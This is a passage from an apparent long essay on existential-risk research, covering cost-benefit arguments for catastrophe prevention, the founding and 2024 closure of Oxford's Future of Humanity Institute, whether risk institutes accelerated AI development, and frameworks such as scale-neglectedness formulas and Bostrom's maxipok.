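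Research on defences can also create dangers. A spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could push one towards it. Thorstad notes that Ord thinks developing this technology would be a bad idea, because people would probably use it for mining and war, and these uses would be more likely to send asteroids towards the Earth than away from it.

Bostrom also worried that few institutions can act sensibly against hypothetical dangers, and that governments might use speculative ones to excuse aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties. Attempts at precaution could then increase existential risk overall. Bostrom himself had argued in 2002 for using force against countries that develop assemblers, and a government could use that argument as an excuse for aggression. GiveWell's reviewers were more hopeful about AI regulation. They guessed that careful study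 would make premature rules less likely, because governments might regulate AI anyway and would do it better if somebody had thought about it first.

A centre is worth having only if it is more likely to help than to do harm. Suppose it has a 2% chance of cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and a 1% chance of raising it by the same amount (these numbers are also invented). It would then save, on average, 80,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. If the chance of harm were 3% instead, it would cause 80,000 deaths on average.

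In 2013 Bostrom thought that funding analysis of many existential risks, and of possible ways to reduce them, was perhaps the most cost-effective thing anyone could do. Analysis is cheap, and it can lead to useful advice against a project, as with asteroids. This favours studying a danger before building anything to prevent it.

### The case from people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley asked whether the United States would benefit its own citizens by spending more on prevention, without counting benefits to future generations. They used standard cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already apply to areas such as road safety.

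Shulman and Thornley defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Ord had estimated the chances over the next century at 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these estimates imply a 17% chance of a global catastrophe in that period, or about 1.85% in a decade. Such a catastrophe would kill more than half of the world's population, which is under nine billion, so each American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. Shulman and Thornley put this at about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

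They proposed a programme that included vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, arms control and AI safety research. They expected it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The table sets out their calculation.

| Step | Result |
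|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death (at least 5/9 of 0.1 percentage points) | 0.055 percentage points |
| Lives saved on average among 330 million Americans | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life, the Department of Transportation's lowest figure | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting by 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Part of this that benefits Americans already alive (about 80%) | $517 billion |

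The programme therefore passes the test even if only present-day Americans count. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious figures throughout. They consider a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk a better estimate. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

The cut in risk is the weakest number. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like this one and judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That would remove about a twentieth of the risk they start from, which is believable. But if the true risk is only a tenth as high, the programme would have to remove more than half of it to achieve the same cut.

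Spending to prevent pandemics is easier to defend because it does not depend on guesses about unprecedented events. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the proposed measures would cost.

These figures complicate Bostrom's point about public goods. If one country would gain from paying for the whole programme, the temptation to let others pay cannot fully explain why it has not done so. Short election cycles and a reluctance to think about extinction may be just as important.

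Shulman and Thornley object that acting on the argument from future lives would require too much sacrifice in a democracy. If preventing extinction outweighs everything else, a government should cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for even tiny reductions in risk. It might build sealed underground colonies and train the residents to restart civilization. Voters would soon remove any government that tried this. Shulman and Thornley think that policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much, and that voters would accept them.

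Most of their $400 billion would buy equipment and services. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, but nothing specifically for a centre like the one at Oxford. With a budget of $1 million a year, such a centre would repay its cost four times over if its advice saved 0.01 per cent of the programme's spending.

This argument supports a centre for global catastrophic risk more than one for existential risk. If only people alive today count, a war that kills everyone is scarcely worse than one that kills 99% of them, though Parfit thought it much worse. The argument also gives little reason to pay for refuges whose main purpose is to help civilization recover. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, to persuade the public that such refuges are worth having. They want governments to build them only to the extent that people are willing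 to pay.

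## How the institutes were founded and what became of them

Between 1986 and 2014, people worried about runaway technology founded eight organizations that helped make human extinction a subject of research. Transhumanists, or people close to the movement, founded the first five. The founders of the other three were mostly academics and technology entrepreneurs from outside it.

| Year | Organization | Main founders | Transhumanist founders? | Purpose at the start |
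|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Foresight Institute | Eric Drexler, Christine Peterson | Yes | Prepare society for nanotechnology |
| 2000 | Singularity Institute | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yes | Bring about superintelligence |
| 2002 | Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | Chris Phoenix, Mike Treder | Yes (Treder) | Prepare governments for nanofactories |
| 2002 | Lifeboat Foundation | Eric Klien | Close to the movement | Build defences against new technologies |
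| 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute | Nick Bostrom | Yes | Understand humanity's long-term prospects |
| 2011 | Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | Seth Baum, Tony Barrett | No | Apply risk analysis to the largest dangers |
| 2012 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | No | Study technologies that might cause extinction |
| 2014 | Future of Life Institute | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and three others | No | Steer powerful technologies towards good uses |

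### From nanotechnology to superintelligence

Drexler and Peterson started the Foresight Institute in California in the year *Engines of Creation* appeared. They expected assemblers to be developed and wanted people to understand and debate the technology before it arrived. The institute therefore both promoted nanotechnology and warned about it. It gave prizes for progress towards building with atomic precision and drew up the safety guidelines for replicators. It still exists and has expanded into AI safety, ageing and brain technology.

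Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute at 20, with money from the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. By 2005, when the institute moved to Silicon Valley, he had turned from trying to hasten superintelligence to studying its dangers. In 2006 the institute began holding the Singularity Summit, a conference partly funded by PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. The *San Francisco Chronicle* called the first summit a coming-out party for transhumanism.

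The institute still had little money in 2011 and used four apartments in Berkeley as offices. In December 2012 it sold its name, its web address and the Summit to Singularity University, a school that the optimist Kurzweil had co-founded. A month later it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky's group continued to work on how to survive the Singularity.

Phoenix and Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology because they expected nanofactories within a couple of decades and saw no government preparing for them. Treder later became managing director of the IEET, a transhumanist think tank. The center had focused on one technology, so it had little left to do when no assembler appeared, and it has been inactive for many years.

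In the early 1990s Klien tried to launch a libertarian country on a floating platform. After the September 11 attacks he began to worry about what terrorists could do with new technologies, and he set up the Lifeboat Foundation to promote a "shield" against each danger and, in case the shields failed, self-sufficient colonies in space. The foundation gathered a very long list of volunteer advisers and runs a blog, but it has had much less influence on research than the institutes that paid researchers.

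### James Martin's money

By 2003 Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford. Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher who wrote about human enhancement, told him that James Martin planned to fund research on the future. Martin had made a fortune in information technology, written more than 100 books and lived on his own island in Bermuda. He believed that the twenty-first century would make or break humanity. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) repeats a story that Bostrom won Martin over at a university dinner, though Bostrom remembers no single turning point.

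In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. According to Sandberg, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) received £1.3 million through Martin's programme between 2006 and 2012, less than 2% of the gift. The first grant was enough to employ a few people for three years. FHI nevertheless promised on its first website "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects".

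Bostrom hired three salaried researchers. Sandberg, one of the first, moved into the philosopher Derek Parfit's house, where Bostrom was already lodging. The group's first major project was on the ethics of enhancing human abilities, because the European Union would pay for it. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the staff produced 40 journal papers and five books.

FHI had a modest budget for a decade. Up to 2016, about 60% of its money came from the Martin School, 20% from private donors and 20% from the insurer Amlin, which wanted to know whether insurers that rely on the same few catastrophe models might fail together. The success of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* then attracted larger sums. FHI researchers received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants and €2 million from the European Research Council. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook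 co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 donation was the largest the philosophy faculty had ever received, and about three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors together had given FHI up to 2016.

Just before the pandemic FHI had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors, in an office with too few desks. It hired people on contracts of two or three years and offered extensions to perhaps 30%. Oxford makes it nearly impossible to dismiss anyone, so short contracts let Bostrom take a chance on unusual candidates. They also meant that FHI could lose most of its staff within three years if it stopped hiring.

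### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 the philosophy faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. Ough dates the freeze to late that year and says negotiations occasionally eased it. FHI never spent a large part of the £13.3 million, partly because of the freeze and partly because the faculty had few people to process appointments.

FHI and the university had been irritating each other for years. FHI's staff complained about delays, and one administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. University administrators criticized them for using Gmail and for travelling without risk assessments. Philosophers in the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that might matter to the world, and most of its employees were not philosophers.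 Several of FHI's members told Ough that relations worsened when a new faculty chair arrived in 2018.

Some of the delays had consequences outside Oxford. Early in the pandemic, FHI researchers built a forecasting service that advised several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Kulveit, who led it, wanted to expand it worldwide and warn of second waves. A donor offered the money, but university rules made it too difficult to accept it and hire outside programmers, so the expansion did not happen.

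FHI also made things worse for itself. It asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which the university resented. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI manager, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned. In his resignation letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticized him for delegating badly and neglecting the university. Somebody passed the letter to the faculty, which Bostrom thought set FHI back by about a year. Sandberg accepts much of the criticism, writing that FHI invested too little in university politics, misjudged how its messages would sound to outsiders and failed to reorganize as it grew.

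By the summer of 2022, FHI had returned to its 2017 staff size. That autumn, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in a huge fraud. Bankman-Fried had been a leading donor to effective altruism and had been planning many gifts to longtermist projects. FHI, which by then shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism, suffered by association.

The next scandal came in January 2023, when Bostrom published an email he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, along with an apology. He had learned that Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism, had found the email. In it Bostrom, then 23, wrote that he liked the sentence "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and thought it was true. He said this did not mean he disliked Black people, and used a racial slur to show how he thought others would hear the sentence. In the apology he called the email disgusting and repudiated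 it, but he also wrote that whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups was outside his expertise. Many readers, including some at FHI, thought the apology made matters worse.

Oxford suspended Bostrom and investigated him. For months he could not contact his colleagues, and the university would not discuss FHI's future with anyone else because he was the director. In August 2023 a university representative told him that Oxford did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere, and he went back to work.

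Late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. FHI's leaders had considered moving to the physics faculty, joining one of Oxford's colleges or leaving the university, but they valued the university's name and had never settled on a plan. In March 2024 an IT worker told Lewis Hammond, one of the last researchers, that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

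The university has said very little about its reasons. It began its statement with "We regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research" and acknowledged FHI's contribution to an emerging field. Bostrom says Oxford told him that it lacked the administrative capacity to manage FHI and that the email had played no part in the decision, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

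Nearly all the detail therefore comes from one side. Sandberg warns that his report is neither unbiased nor complete, and the faculty chair declined to speak to Ough. The email cannot explain the freeze, which began more than two years before the email became public, but it may have lost FHI allies when it needed them. The faculty did not object to the subject as such, since the Global Priorities Institute, which worked on some of the same questions in a more conventional academic style, continued there after FHI closed. The best-supported explanation is a long quarrel over administration to which both sides contributed.

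### The institutes that came later

Baum and Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in the United States in 2011 to apply professional risk analysis to dangers that specialists usually studied one at a time. It is not part of any university and has stayed very small.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge grew out of a conversation in a taxi. Price, a philosopher, shared the taxi with Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype, during a conference in Copenhagen in 2011. Tallinn told him that in pessimistic moments he thought himself as likely to die from an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. Price was about to take up a chair at Cambridge and introduced Tallinn to Rees, who had already written a book on the dangers facing civilization. The three announced the centre in 2012. Ó hÉigeartaigh was its first executive director and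 for a time also worked for FHI.

None of the three founders was a prominent transhumanist, but Tallinn had come to the subject by reading Yudkowsky. A transhumanist argument therefore reached Cambridge through someone who did not need to share the movement's other hopes. Much the same happened at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Tallinn founded two years later with the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. Elon Musk soon funded its first research grants.

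### The survivors in 2026

MIRI has changed the most. Until about 2022 its main work was technical research on how to build a safe superintelligence. Its leaders then concluded that this research would not succeed in time. Since 2023 they have concentrated on persuading governments and the public to halt the development of superintelligence, though a little technical research continues. MIRI (2025) reported spending about $7.1 million in 2025 and forecast a budget of about $8 million for 2026, with $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, much of it on how countries could verify a halt. About seven people work on communications.

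Most of MIRI's large donors made their money in technology. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists donors who have given at least half a million dollars, including Tallinn, Thiel's foundation, Open Philanthropy, Vitalik Buterin and three anonymous investors in Buterin's cryptocurrency, Ethereum. One of the anonymous investors first gave in 2026.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is much richer. Its *Financial Statements* record spending of $46.2 million in 2025, while ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* lists $17.4 million for 2024. The 2025 total included $26.7 million in grants to other charities, $5.8 million for marketing and communications, and $5 million for FLI's payroll.

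In 2025 one donor provided 99% of FLI's income. The donor was almost certainly the Lightcone Foundation, a related organization that gave FLI $45.2 million and has FLI's executive director on its board. The money probably came originally from Buterin, who gave FLI a large amount of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu in 2021. Future of Life Institute's *Finances* describes him as FLI's largest donor by far and says that part of his gift serves as an endowment. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* values the gift at $665.8 million.

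Buterin is no longer happy with the result. In March 2026 he said he had expected FLI to raise $10–25 million from the coins, but it had raised about $500 million, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*. He complained that FLI had moved from a broad programme on existential risk to cultural and political campaigning about AI. He also thought the safeguards it wanted built into AI models and DNA-making machines would break too easily, and he preferred open-source defensive technology, according to Ergin's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Concerns Over FLI’s Shift In Strategy*. Because he gave the money unconditionally, FLI is protected from pressure by its biggest donor, but hardly anyone outside can make it change course.

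The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigns publicly on AI. In March 2026 it joined trade unions, Christian groups and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for people to stay in charge of AI. FLI also grades AI companies in a regular safety index and has held a one-day assembly for campaigners in Washington. It still lists biotechnology and nuclear weapons among its concerns.

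The Cambridge centre remains a university research group and covers biological and environmental dangers as well as AI. It has therefore stayed open so far, unlike FHI.

Toby Ord and several other former FHI staff now work at Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford that studies the transition to superintelligence and has no tie to the university. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a 2026 budget of $4.1 million for the equivalent of 13 full-time staff, or $5.1 million for 16 if it could expand. Sandberg has joined a new institute in Stockholm. Bostrom has left academia, saying he has had enough of it.

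### What they started and whom they persuaded

FHI's most successful projects tended to continue outside it. In 2017 Allan Dafoe set up an AI governance team, which became the largest group at FHI. The team left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and is now the Centre for the Governance of AI. Katja Grace, working with Owain Evans and others, began the project that became AI Impacts, which gathers experts' views on what to expect from AI. The blog *Overcoming Bias*, which FHI helped start in 2006, led to LessWrong, the forum where much of the argument about AI safety has taken place. While at FHI, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, one of the first organizations of effective altruism, a movement that later supplied most of the field's money. The Cambridge centre also has a spin-off, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which it launched in 2016 with FHI and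 other partners.

The quality of the research is harder to judge, and two people who know it well disagree about it. Carla Cremer, a former FHI scholar, told Ough that a good part of it was poor and perhaps harmful to efforts to understand global risk. She also blamed Bostrom's autocratic leadership for ignoring signs of trouble. Baum thought FHI had earned its prominence through years of serious work, unlike famous writers who pronounce on the end of civilization without studying it. He runs a separate institute and had less reason than FHI's own staff to flatter it.

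Politicians have listened to the institutes. At least eight FHI researchers spoke to the British parliament. Ord advised the office of the UN Secretary-General, and Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, quoted Ord's *The Precipice* at the UN General Assembly in 2021. The Cambridge centre helped set up a group of British members of parliament concerned with future generations. But it is difficult to find a law that the institutes clearly brought about before 2023.

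MIRI's recent influence is easier to trace, at least as far as proposed laws. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, reports that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* persuaded Greg Casar, an American congressman, that AI might cause extinction. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, writes that Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have since announced legislation to ban superintelligence, and that Alex Sobel introduced a bill with the same aim in the British parliament in September 2026. Mowshowitz and Miotti both want AI developers to slow down or stop, so they may overstate the book's effect. Other events also helped. After AI agents broke into real companies that summer and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Nate Soares, MIRI's president, found members of Congress dropping into his meetings to ask how much time they had.

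Soares told the Brazilian magazine Exame that he now wants the United States and China to treat advanced chips like the material for nuclear bombs, with known locations and international monitoring (*'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'*, 2026). So far no government has agreed to this.

### Did they speed up AI?

The most serious charge against the institutes is that they helped create the companies they now warn about. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said much the same of Yudkowsky, though as a compliment. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

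The institutes' link to DeepMind is well documented. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute for his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines. In 2010 Legg and Demis Hassabis were looking for an investor willing to back a company with no product and an aim that most scientists considered eccentric. They went to the Singularity Summit, where Hassabis knew he would find Thiel. Hassabis caught his attention by talking about chess. Thiel's fund became DeepMind's first important investor, and Tallinn also invested. Hassabis also spoke at FHI's first conference on AI, in January 2011, where Bostrom handed out an early draft of *Superintelligence*.

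The founding of OpenAI followed Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014. Musk, who read and praised *Superintelligence* that year, feared that one company would control the technology. Altman called the book the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that nobody could stop people from developing AI, so it would be better if somebody other than Google did it first. They announced OpenAI that December. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million, mainly to influence how it handled safety.

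A group of OpenAI's staff left because they wanted to take more care, and founded Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment, of $124 million, in 2021, and Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million the next year. Each of the three companies began partly as an attempt to develop AI more safely than somebody else would, and each became another rival for the others to keep up with.

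Safety research also made AI more useful. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who had both spent time at FHI, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly. The researchers wanted machines to learn what people want. The method also turned models that only continued a piece of text into assistants that followed instructions, which made them far easier to sell.

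The institutes' defenders can answer that AI would have advanced without any of this. The 2012 breakthrough in image recognition came from a university laboratory in Toronto. In 2017, Google researchers trying to improve machine translation invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Demand for video games led to faster chips. Google was already investing heavily in neural networks before it bought DeepMind, and by the time Anthropic needed billions of dollars, Amazon and Google were willing to supply them.

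This reply is much stronger for recent years than for 2010. Money is easy to replace when many investors want to provide it, but very few did when Hassabis went looking for Thiel. Without the Summit, DeepMind might have started later or settled for a narrower aim that ordinary investors understood. Musk might then not have seen the need for OpenAI. The race plausibly began some years earlier because of the Summit, but the chips and methods it depended on would have arrived at about the same time anyway, which limits how much difference an early start could make.

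Tallinn has said that he invested in DeepMind partly to stay close to the company and argue for safety from inside, and he did help to interest its founders in AI safety. His position is still awkward, because he has profited from the growth of leading AI companies while sitting on the board of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. FLI accepts no money from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. According to its finance page, Tallinn is one of five directors and follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others.

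Bostrom told Ough that it was too early to say whether FHI had done more good than harm, though he was confident that it had helped people to think about these questions sooner. Those people arguably included the companies' founders, who learned from *Superintelligence* that AI might be extremely dangerous and that whoever built it first might control the future. Anyone who warns the world about a powerful technology also draws attention to its power. This problem was worse for the institutes because for years they had few readers, and a large share of them wanted to build AI.

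An earlier start on AI would do less harm if safety research had also started earlier by the same amount. The institutes did bring that research forward, and dozens of FHI's former staff now work on AI in companies, think tanks and governments. But AI companies have spent most of their money on making models more capable, and there is still no method for controlling a superintelligence.

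## How research centres choose what to work on

In 2016 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford set three tests for a research question. The question had to be critically important for humanity's future, other researchers had to be unduly neglecting it, and FHI's staff needed some idea of how to answer it or at least learn something useful. Other groups use formulas, rules of thumb or scores out of ten. All of these methods apply a rule to estimates, such as how bad a danger is and how many people already study it, to produce a list of projects.

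FHI's tests exclude many worthy subjects. Climate change is important, but thousands of scientists already work on it. If people are living in a computer simulation, it would be important to know what might make somebody switch it off. Almost nobody studies this, but it is hard to see how anyone could find out.

FHI had used something like these tests from the start. Sandberg quotes Bostrom's first progress report, from April 2006, which described an "opportunistic research agenda" aimed at questions the staff could analyse and on which new insights would help humanity most. The report did not mention neglect, but the staff agreed early on to leave many good topics to other people or to the future. Sandberg compares their attitude to that of the mathematician Richard Hamming, who asked scientists what the important problems in their field were and why they were not working on them.

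The mission statements of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) were vague. In 2005 it planned to study how technology "may change human beings and transform the human condition". By 2008 it wanted to bring excellent scholarship to "big picture questions for humanity", and in 2017 it was exploring "what we can do now to ensure a long flourishing future". The emphasis moved from understanding the future to improving it, while the broad questions and the commitment to research stayed the same. None of the versions Sandberg reprints mentions AI, extinction or existential risk, so they do little to explain what FHI studied. Its *Annual Review 2016* is more specific, listing technical AI safety, AI strategy, biotechnology safety and "macrostrategy", the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term future.

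### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

A question either passes FHI's tests or fails them. Donors often want a number instead, so that they can compare a huge problem that many people work on with a smaller one that hardly anyone does. Around 2013 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, proposed judging problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Owen Cotton-Barratt turned these into a formula in late 2014. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* explains the version that this careers advice organization uses:

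good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The three ratios measure scale, solvability and neglectedness. Multiplying them cancels the percentages and leaves the good that an extra dollar does. Scale is the good that solving the problem would do. Solvability is the share of the problem that doubling its resources would solve. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, a doubling might remove 10–100% of the damage where progress is easy, but only 1% where it is slow. Neglectedness depends on current spending, because an extra dollar is a thousand times larger as a share of a $1 million field than of a $1 billion field.

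The table applies the formula to three dangers, using invented numbers for all the inputs. The good done is the average number of lives saved among the 8 billion people now alive.

| | Accidental gray goo | AI | Engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction this century | 0.001% | 5% | 2% |
| Average deaths | 80,000 | 400 million | 160 million |
| Reduction in risk from doubling the spending | 10% | 2% | 10% |
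| Current spending per year | $1 million | $500 million | $2 billion |
| Lives saved per extra $1 million a year | 8,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 |

AI ranks first by a small margin. Gray goo ties with engineered pandemics because it receives so little funding, even though its expected death toll is 2,000 times lower.

Small changes in the assumptions reorder the list. If accidental gray goo has a 0.01% chance of killing everyone, which is Pamlin and Armstrong's figure for all of nanotechnology, an extra million in spending saves 80,000 lives and gray goo comes first. If the chance of extinction from AI is 0.38%, the superforecasters' median, AI falls to about 1,200 lives per million and comes last. AI also loses its lead over pandemics if doubling the spending removes 1% of the risk instead of 2%, and nobody can estimate the effect of safety research that precisely.

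The ranking also changes as funding grows. The first extra million doubles spending on gray goo, but the next doubling costs $2 million. If the second doubling removes only as much risk as the first, it saves half as many lives per dollar. Even with the higher estimate of 0.01%, AI becomes the better choice once gray goo has received an extra $7 million a year. A small, neglected danger may therefore deserve a few researchers but not a large institute.

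*Against neglectedness*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight with little justification. Its formula favours neglected problems if each doubling of resources achieves about as much as the last. But some work achieves almost nothing until it reaches a certain size. A project that is one laboratory trial short of a working vaccine may be a better use of money than an empty field. A field may also be empty because experts looked at it and found no danger.

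Counting future generations would not change the order in the table, because it would multiply the value of preventing extinction by the same factor in each column. The order could change if smaller disasters were counted too. For example, if engineered pandemics also had a 10% chance of killing a billion people, and research reduced that risk equally well, an extra million spent on pandemic research would save 13,000 lives instead of 8,000. A centre for global catastrophic risk might therefore spend more on pandemics than a centre for existential risk would, even if they agreed on every probability.

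The most urgent problem for the world may not be the best one for a particular group to work on. In a blog post, *Best problems to work on?*, Sandberg ranked nuclear war first among existential risks, biotechnology second and AI third. But he thought AI might come first for groups like FHI, which could make it less neglected while working out how much priority it deserved. This is a good reason for a small centre to study a danger it is unsure about, since a few salaries are a cheap way to find out whether a larger effort is worthwhile.

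A research centre's choice of projects also depends on what it values. The Center on Long-Term Risk is mainly concerned with preventing suffering on an enormous scale. Its *Open Research Questions* scores possible projects out of ten and notes whether each needs new research or only a summary of existing work. It gives a ten to the question of how much suffering would result from AI that people control, compared with AI that they do not. A centre concerned only with preventing extinction would probably have given priority to a different question.

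### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

The formula requires an estimate of how much good a project does, and nobody can make one for effects that might last billions of years. In 2002 Bostrom suggested a simpler rule, maxipok: maximize the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. People get little satisfaction from preventing something that has never hurt anyone, and he hoped the rule would draw effort away from what he called "feel-good projects".

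Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Suppose one policy leaves a 1% chance of extinction and another leaves a 50% chance. Extinction is the worst case under both, so maximin ignores the difference in probability, while maxipok favours the safer policy. Bostrom pointed out that no policy can rule out extinction, since some cosmic accident could destroy the Earth. Anyone who followed maximin would therefore have to plan as though extinction were coming, which Bostrom joked meant that everyone should start partying.

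Twelve years later, Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, compared maxipok to the scoring system in a chess program. The program cannot calculate every line of play to the end, so it looks perhaps a dozen moves ahead and scores the resulting positions by rough signs of strength, such as the number of pieces left and the safety of the king. Economists do something similar when they judge policies by income, unemployment and inequality. Bostrom likewise uses the avoidance of existential disaster as a rough sign that the very long run is going well.

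He accepted that maxipok sometimes gives the wrong answer. A policy that slightly increased the risk of extinction might be worth adopting if it made a future of vast suffering much less likely. The rule also leaves out changes that make the future somewhat better or worse without ruining it.

### Considerations that reverse a plan

Bostrom's talk was mainly about a deeper problem with choosing priorities. An idea or fact may come to light that would require a major change of direction, not just a small correction. Bostrom calls this a crucial consideration. He compares it to a hiker who has carefully worked out the best direction and how much water to carry, then notices that the compass needle is loose, which makes more careful work with the compass useless. His own argument for putting safety ahead of speed in settling space is an example of a crucial consideration.

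Crucial considerations can also reverse one another. Bostrom illustrated this with a series of arguments about whether to fund nanotechnology, some of which come from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*.

| Consideration | What to do |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology could improve medicine, manufacturing and energy | Fund it |
| It could also produce new weapons of mass destruction | Do not fund it |
| Somebody will develop it anyway, and responsible people should get there first | Fund it |
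| Responsible people are already ahead, so more money only leaves less time to prepare | Do not fund it |
| Serious preparation begins only when a big project does, and a project that starts early takes longer | Fund it now |
| Superintelligence could reduce the danger from nanotechnology, but not the other way round, so it should come first | Oppose funding |
| Opposition would alienate the scientists who could add safeguards | Work with them instead |

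Bostrom saw no clear reason to think that the last argument was final. This debate lost its urgency because nobody managed to build an assembler, a reason that is not in the table. But people have since used several of the same arguments about AI, as Altman did when he proposed what became OpenAI.

He thought such reversals were especially common for people trying to do the most good over the very long run. People who want a healthy family and a successful career can learn from the mistakes of the billions who have tried, but nobody has experience of steering a civilization for a billion years. The goal is also hard to state, since philosophers do not know how to compare outcomes in a universe that may contain infinite amounts of good and bad. And humanity may be near a turning point, such as the arrival of superintelligence, so that people are only beginning to see what will matter.

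Much of FHI's work on macrostrategy involved searching for further crucial considerations. Sandberg gives the example of realizing that people have overlooked the moral importance of a large group of beings. In its last years FHI began a programme on "digital minds", led by the philosopher Robert Long, to study what sentient AI systems would mean for ethics and policy.

This approach suits a research centre because it makes thinking more valuable than immediate action. But a centre that changed plans after every new argument would finish little. The table also makes the arguments look equally important, when annoying some scientists matters much less than creating a new weapon of mass destruction. One sensible response is to favour work that would be useful whichever arguments turn out to be right, such as training people to judge new ones.

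### Better and worse ways to survive

The main recent challenge to maxipok comes from the Oxford non-profit Forethought. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, the philosopher MacAskill separated humanity's chance of surviving from how well people do if it survives. He used scale, neglectedness and tractability to assess work on improving the second.

The expected value of the future is the chance that humanity survives multiplied by the value it would achieve if it did. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve 25% of the best possible value (both numbers are invented). The expected value is 20% of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise it to 25%, but making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%. Improving the future may therefore add far more value than ensuring survival, although this does not show that people know how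 to improve it.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper, presents a case in which maxipok gives bad advice. Terrorists have a 1% chance of killing everyone with engineered diseases. A strong world government would eliminate that risk, but it would also permanently reduce diversity and entrench authoritarian control, which would make the future 5% less valuable. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the value of the future if people do avoid it. The subscript *b* stands for doing nothing and *x* for forming the government. The change in expected value is

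(*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

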